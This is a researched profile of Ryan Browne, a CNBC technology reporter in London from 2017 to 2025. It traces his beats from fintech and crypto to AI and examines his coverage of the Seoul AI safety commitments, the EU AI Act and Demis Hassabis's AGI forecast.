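# Ryan Browne, technology journalist at CNBC in London, 2017 to 2025

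## His career and beats according to notices, profiles and an interview

Ryan Browne is a technology journalist who worked in London for CNBC, the American business news organisation, from 2017 to 2025. He started there as an intern and became a technology correspondent. He said his beat included cryptocurrency, video games, regulation and fintech, which refers to companies such as Revolut and Klarna that offer financial services mainly through software. He later added artificial intelligence.

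### Career and departure

In *Tech reporter Browne departing CNBC*, a notice a few lines long on Talking Biz News, a trade site about business journalism, Chris Roush (2025) reported on 26 September 2025 that Browne was leaving after more than eight years. Browne had started as an intern in 2017, so he must have arrived by September of that year. He had also interned at The Week, a news magazine, and the Newham Recorder, a local newspaper in east London, and had graduated from the University of Westminster. Roush did not date the degree or the other two internships, or say when Browne became a reporter at CNBC.

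Roush did not say why Browne left, when his last working day was or where he would work next. No reliable report of a later job had appeared by December 2026.

Two months after that notice, CNBC filled a similar-sounding job. On 25 November 2025 Roush (2025), in *CNBC hires Nicol-Schwarz as a tech reporter in Europe*, reported that Kai Nicol-Schwarz was joining from Sifted, a Financial Times-backed publication on European startups. Nicol-Schwarz would cover technology across Europe and the Middle East and write CNBC International's technology newsletter, "Beyond the Valley". Roush did not mention Browne or describe Nicol-Schwarz as a replacement, though the hire may have been one. The two reporters' subjects only partly match. In 2026 SXSW London's *Kai Nicol-Schwarz*, a festival profile, listed Nicol-Schwarz's subjects as the building of AI infrastructure, "tech sovereignty" (roughly, Europe's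 wish to depend less on foreign technology), startups and their investors, and the moves of large American technology companies in the region. It did not list fintech or video games, which are both prominent in Browne's later profiles.

Two speaker profiles still described Browne as CNBC's tech correspondent in 2026, after he had left. London Tech Week's *Ryan Browne* was online that April, and Blockworks' *Ryan Browne*, on a site that covers crypto, appears in a copy from March. They were probably out of date because conferences seldom update these short biographies, often supplied by the speakers, once an event is over. London Tech Week's page lists his sessions from June 2024. Blockworks' page had the same wording in January 2025, eight months before the notice of his departure, and again in January 2026, and kept it when the site moved to a new web address. The profiles describe Browne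 at the time they were written and don't show where he worked in 2026.

### His beats in the profiles

Two of the profiles have no date, so putting them in order takes some guesswork. The earliest is probably Eventible's *Ryan Browne*, from a directory of event speakers. In it Browne wrote, in the first person, that he focused on crypto, video games, and startups and venture capital in Europe. He also presented videos on new trends "from NFTs to green energy" and contributed to CNBC's Beyond the Valley podcast, about technology news outside the United States. NFTs are digital tokens that record ownership of something, usually a picture, and they were at the height of fashion in 2021 and 2022. That suggests a date for the profile, though it is an inference and somebody could have written the text a little earlier or later. AI is not in it. (The same page lists a bachelor's degree in English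 Literature, presumably the Westminster one.)

By June 2024, London Tech Week was describing Browne as focusing on fintech, regulation, video games and AI. Video games had also been in the earlier list, but crypto was no longer named as a current beat and appeared only as the subject of a video series he had led.

MWC Barcelona's *Ryan Browne*, written for the mobile industry's annual trade show, lists much the same subjects as the London text: financial technology, digital policy, the changing business of video games, and the "opportunities and threats" of artificial intelligence. It is also undated, but it refers to Emmett Shear as the former head of Twitch, the video streaming service, so the wording dates from after he stepped down in March 2023. The word "threats" suggests that Browne did not see AI as product news alone. The other profiles don't indicate what kind of AI story he had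 in mind.

Judging by the profiles, Browne added AI to his self-description sometime between about 2022 and June 2024. Speaker biographies are poor evidence for a more precise date because people trim them to suit the event, and a reporter can spend much of their time on a subject long before listing it, or list it while spending little time on it. At London Tech Week, where his profile named AI, his two sessions were a fireside chat called "The Digitization of Everything" and a panel on the future of gaming.

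Blockworks named only European corporate news as Browne's primary focus, but its text appears to be the same stock biography that MWC Barcelona used, without the list of his subjects. The two share most of a sentence, including the phrase "based out of CNBC's main European bureau in London". The shorter version is therefore not evidence that his beat was different or that he had not yet taken up AI. The overlap also supports the idea that Browne or CNBC wrote the biography and the sites pasted it in.

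### The work the profiles credit to him

Of the four profiles, only London Tech Week's names specific pieces of work: a fintech list, two scoops and the crypto video series, which was meant to explain crypto to a mainstream audience. The list and the scoops can be partly checked against other publications.

The list is CNBC's "World's Top Fintech Companies", which it publishes with the data company Statista. Browne "led coverage" of it, a phrase best read literally, because Statista largely chose the companies. CNBC (2024) explained in a press release that, for the 2024 edition, Statista scored each company by weighting performance indicators from its own research and from open applications. It chose 250 companies in eight market segments from more than 2,000 that were eligible; 116 were American and 30 British. CNBC's visible editorial addition was one "Editor's Pick" per segment, which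 was new that year. The release does not name Browne. It is dated 10 July 2024, a month after London Tech Week, so unless somebody revised his profile afterwards, the credit in it must refer to the first edition, of 2023. The project continued after he left CNBC, and by August 2026 it was in its fourth year and had grown to 500 companies, according to SME Finance Forum's *World's Top Fintech Companies 2026* (2026).

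That press release also shows how a fintech reporter like Browne could end up writing about AI without changing desks. In it, CNBC called AI a common focus of the listed companies and gave Klarna and Mastercard as examples of firms adding it to existing products. He already covered Klarna. MWC Barcelona named Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, among the people Browne had interviewed, along with Nikolay Storonsky of Revolut and Shear.

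The first scoop concerned Synthesia, a London startup whose software generates videos of lifelike artificial presenters reading a customer's script. On 13 June 2023 the company announced that it had raised $90 million in a Series C, a later-stage round of venture funding. Accel led the round and the chipmaker Nvidia took part, at a valuation of $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI video creation startup Synthesia reels in $90M from investors* (2023). Slator's *Synthesia Series C* credited CNBC for the valuation, so CNBC reported it early enough for another publication to use it as a source. It is harder to tell whether CNBC was first, because the company announced the round publicly on the same day. Companies often give a funding story to one outlet a little before the rest, and "scoop" may mean only that here.

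The second has better support. In February 2023 CNBC reported that Robert Kniaz, co-founder of the London venture capital firm Hoxton Ventures, planned to leave and start his own fund. Venture Capital Journal's *Hoxton’s newest partner is a Google vet who will help companies scale* later quoted that report at length and added no firmer evidence. When the journal asked the other co-founder, Hussein Kanji, whether the firm had hired its new partner because of the planned exit, he replied by email only that Hoxton was "consciously building out the firm". Other reporters had to cite CNBC for the news, which supports calling it a scoop. London Tech Week's profile refers to Kniaz's "exit" but omits CNBC's statements that the departure was "not imminent" and that he would continue managing Hoxton's three funds in the meantime.

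In both cases the trade press credited CNBC without naming the author. The attribution to Browne therefore relies on his profile, which there is no particular reason to doubt.

### How he chose stories

The fullest account of Browne's judgment comes from a 2024 interview with Cole Garry of SBS Communications. Roush (2024) published an excerpt that October in *How CNBC tech reporter Browne approaches his beat*. Garry asked how public relations people and the companies they work with should think about Browne's coverage. Browne first advised them to read his CNBC author page (which this report does not use as a source), see what he was writing, and work out what he had missed.

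Browne said he was "a sucker" for emerging technologies and for how the biggest technology companies were using them. He said he would always focus more on those companies, naming Google, Meta, Amazon, Apple and OpenAI. In Europe, he usually meant the larger fintechs and "unicorns" (startups worth $1 billion or more), such as Klarna, Revolut, and the app-based banks Monzo and Starling. He was less likely to read a pitch from a small or early-stage company. He generally preferred companies with revenue above £100 million, but acknowledged that this could not always apply, especially to startups.

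One way for a startup to get past this was to do something "genuinely groundbreaking" or something nobody else was doing the same way. It helped if large technology or enterprise firms were interested in funding or working with it, because that made the story slightly more interesting to CNBC's readers.

By the autumn of 2024, Browne was listing OpenAI, an AI developer, alongside four long-established public companies as one whose news he would routinely follow.

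Browne did not discuss what these preferences meant for AI coverage, so the following is inference. An AI story would have reached him most easily if it involved a large company. A launch by Google or OpenAI would qualify, as would news from a startup that a large company had funded, such as Synthesia, which his profile calls "Nvidia-backed". Readers of such coverage would learn a good deal about what the largest developers were selling and which young companies investors favoured. They would hear less, or hear later, about a university group, a small nonprofit that tests models, or a startup with a good idea and no famous investor. The exception for groundbreaking work only partly solves this, because a reporter has to read a pitch to learn that the work is groundbreaking, and he was less likely to read pitches without a large company involved, which leaves big-company interest as the signal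 of quality.

It is unclear how much this shaped what he published. He was advising publicists on pitches, and reporters also find stories themselves. He also covered regulation, and a story about a new law does not depend on anyone's revenue. He had opened his advice by inviting publicists to point out the gaps.

CNBC Europe shared Browne's preference for larger companies. Roxhill Media, which advises public relations people on approaching newsrooms, warned in *How and what to pitch to CNBC* that it would be hard to interest CNBC Europe in a profile interview with someone from a small, private company. This is largely because of the audience. According to Roxhill's *How to pitch your next story to CNBC*, CNBC's core online readers work in business, and the news team looks for a business angle in every story. Another reporter at the same desk would probably have passed over many of the same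 small companies. Roxhill's advice, online by May 2024, also noted that technology stories about chips and AI had become increasingly popular with the team, which wanted more of them.

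## Published stories and posts, and the move towards AI

Dated copies with Browne's byline confirm two stories about AI. One, from May 2024, covers safety promises that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul. The other, from March 2025, covers a forecast by Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Browne was therefore reporting on AI by May 2024, a month before London Tech Week listed it among his subjects.

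The aggregator texxr indexes a longer list of stories and posts under his name, but this is weaker evidence because no copy with his byline backs up the entries. Other outlets confirm two of the listed events, but not that Browne covered them. UKTN's *Sunak wants UK to be ‘geographical home of global AI safety’* (2023) reported that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, spoke about AI at London Tech Week, and Bloomberg's *New York Times Sues Microsoft, OpenAI for Copyright Breaches* (2023) reported the newspaper's lawsuit.

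| Date | Subject | Evidence that Browne covered it |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Dispute over a works council (a body that represents employees) at the German app-based bank N26 | texxr only |
| May 2023 | Departure of Revolut's finance chief | texxr only |
| June 2023 | Sunak's talk with Hassabis | texxr only |
| December 2023 | UK competition regulator's review of Microsoft and OpenAI | texxr only |
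| December 2023 | New York Times copyright suit against Microsoft and OpenAI | texxr only |
| May 2024 | AI companies' safety commitments in Seoul | Byline |
| June 2024 | Prince Constantijn of the Netherlands' warning about European AI rules | texxr only |
| August 2024 | CNBC's explainer on the EU AI Act | None: the reprint has no byline |
| October 2024 | Generative AI's share of funding for cloud startups | texxr only |
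| March 2025 | Hassabis's forecast | Byline |
| Up to September 2025 | Continuing fintech stories | texxr only |

If texxr is right, Browne was already covering AI repeatedly in the second half of 2023. That is the best guess for when he began covering it regularly, though May 2024 is the earliest date with firm support. The 2023 entries concern a prime minister, a competition regulator and a newspaper's lawsuit. A general technology reporter in London could easily have covered all three, so they don't show that he had become an AI specialist.

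They also can't show what share of his work was about AI, since that would require a nearly full count of his stories. He doesn't seem to have given up fintech for AI. In the 2024 interview with Cole Garry that Roush excerpted, Browne still named European fintechs among the companies he focused on, and texxr's fintech entries continue until the month his departure was announced.

### The AI summits

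The Seoul story was partly about technology companies and partly about regulation, which Browne already covered. An Australian news site carried it on 22 May 2024 under the title *Tech giants pledge AI safety commitments* (Browne, 2024). Newsio carried the same text under the same title, without a byline (Newsio, 2024).

Companies including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI had agreed to voluntary commitments the day before. Any company that had not yet published a safety framework would publish one explaining how it measured the risks of its most advanced models. The framework would set "red lines", or risks the company considered intolerable, such as automated cyberattacks or help with making bioweapons. If the company could not guarantee to reduce such a risk, it would stop developing the model. Companies would consult "trusted actors", including their home governments where appropriate, on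 these thresholds and publish them before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

The headline described the companies' promise to stop as a "kill switch", which is a poor name because it suggests a device that turns off a running system. The companies had promised to make a decision, under limits that they would largely set themselves. Browne reported that the commitments were voluntary, but did not say what would happen if a company crossed its own red line and carried on.

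It also loosely described "frontier" models as the technology behind generative AI systems such as OpenAI's GPT family. The term usually means only the most capable models of the day, and many generative systems are far less capable.

The only person quoted was Sunak, whose government co-hosted the summit. He called the agreement "a world first" and said it would ensure that the companies provided transparency and accountability. An independent researcher might have questioned the word "ensure". The article explained clearly what the companies had promised, but gave readers little help in judging whether they would keep those promises.

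The story was more useful on the law, reporting that the EU Council, which represents the member states' governments, had approved the EU AI Act the same day. Britain was leaving AI to existing regulators and laws. The government had said it would consider legislating for frontier models but had set no date.

The Seoul commitments built on earlier ones from the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. CNBC's reporter there was Arjun Kharpal, according to the description of the CNBC podcast episode *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?* No story by Browne about Bletchley has turned up. One podcast and one byline are not enough evidence to conclude that Browne took over AI policy from Kharpal between the two summits. Nothing in the Seoul story suggests that Browne travelled there, and it is unclear whether he covered the Paris summit of February 2025.

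### The EU AI Act explainer

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. NBC Connecticut reprinted CNBC's long explainer on it, *World's first major AI law enters into force*, without a byline. Browne may well have written it, since regulation was part of his beat, but no other source confirms this, so it is safer to treat it as an example of CNBC's coverage than of his.

The explainer was mostly about what the law would mean for large American technology companies. It explained the law's main principle, that the rules get stricter as the risk to society rises. The law bans some uses, such as "social scoring" systems that rank citizens using data about them. High-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, are legal but require risk assessments, good training data and records of what the system does. The largest fines are €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever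 is higher.

CNBC correctly told readers that most provisions of the EU's AI Act would not apply until at least 2026, though some of the most important rules now take effect well after that. Transparency requirements for chatbots and AI-generated content took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Axios' August report *Europe's AI Act gets real*. The rules for high-risk uses in areas such as education, biometrics and migration follow in December 2027, and those for AI in physical products in August 2028. The European AI Office, which oversees the law's rules for general-purpose models, can now ask companies for information or for access to their models. At the time of the Axios report, it had not pursued any company for misconduct.

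### The Hassabis forecast

Browne's other confirmed AI story was *AI that can match humans at any task will be here* (Browne, 2025), which CNBC published on 17 March 2025. It covered a briefing that day in DeepMind's London offices, where Hassabis said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities, would start to emerge in the next five or ten years.

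For Hassabis, AGI meant a system that could show every complicated capability people have. He said existing systems fell short because they were "very passive" and, though impressive at certain things, could not do others at all. He expected closing the gap to take "quite a lot of research work".

Some of that work concerned planning, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*, which cited CNBC. Researchers had already built programs that plan well in closed settings such as the board game Go, where fixed rules let a program work out exactly what position each move will lead to. A system working outside a game has no such rules, so it needs what researchers call a world model, a representation of how its surroundings work, to predict the results of its actions. Hassabis thought that world models had progressed well and that combining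 them with planning was the harder problem.

Browne compared this forecast with two that had shorter timelines. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had told CNBC in January 2025 that he expected AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two or three years. Jeetu Patel, chief product officer of the networking company Cisco, thought an example of AGI might appear that same year.

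The comparison is useful, though the three men may not have been predicting the same thing. A system could meet Amodei's standard while failing at a few things that most people can do. That system would not meet Hassabis's standard, which includes all the complicated human capabilities. This difference may explain some of the gap between their dates. The story described AGI as AI "as smart or smarter than humans", which was too vague to resolve this difference.

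At the time, Hassabis counted as one of the more cautious forecasters. The Decoder grouped him with Yann LeCun, then Meta's leading AI researcher, and noted that the median forecast on Metaculus, a prediction site, was 2030, the early end of Hassabis's range. It also reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed AGI predictions as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and wanted AI development to focus on economic benefits.

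Browne's headline kept Hassabis's full range of five to ten years, but "will be here" was firmer than his statement that AGI would start to emerge. *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025), published in Fortune a day later, gave only the early end of the range in its headline. The summary beneath it still gave five to ten years, but anyone who read only the headline would have seen a much more alarming forecast.

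### Browne's own opinions

Hassabis, Amodei and Patel made the forecasts in that story, and Sunak praised the Seoul agreement. Browne did not say in either story whether he agreed with them. The Seoul story reports that regulators and technology leaders had become "increasingly worried" about advanced AI, but not that Browne was worried himself.

No record of Browne's own view on AI risk has turned up. He expressed enthusiasm for emerging technologies to Garry, but someone with that enthusiasm could hold almost any opinion about their dangers. The posts that texxr indexes include a few opinions, including one on the usefulness of stablecoins, which are crypto tokens tied to the value of a currency.
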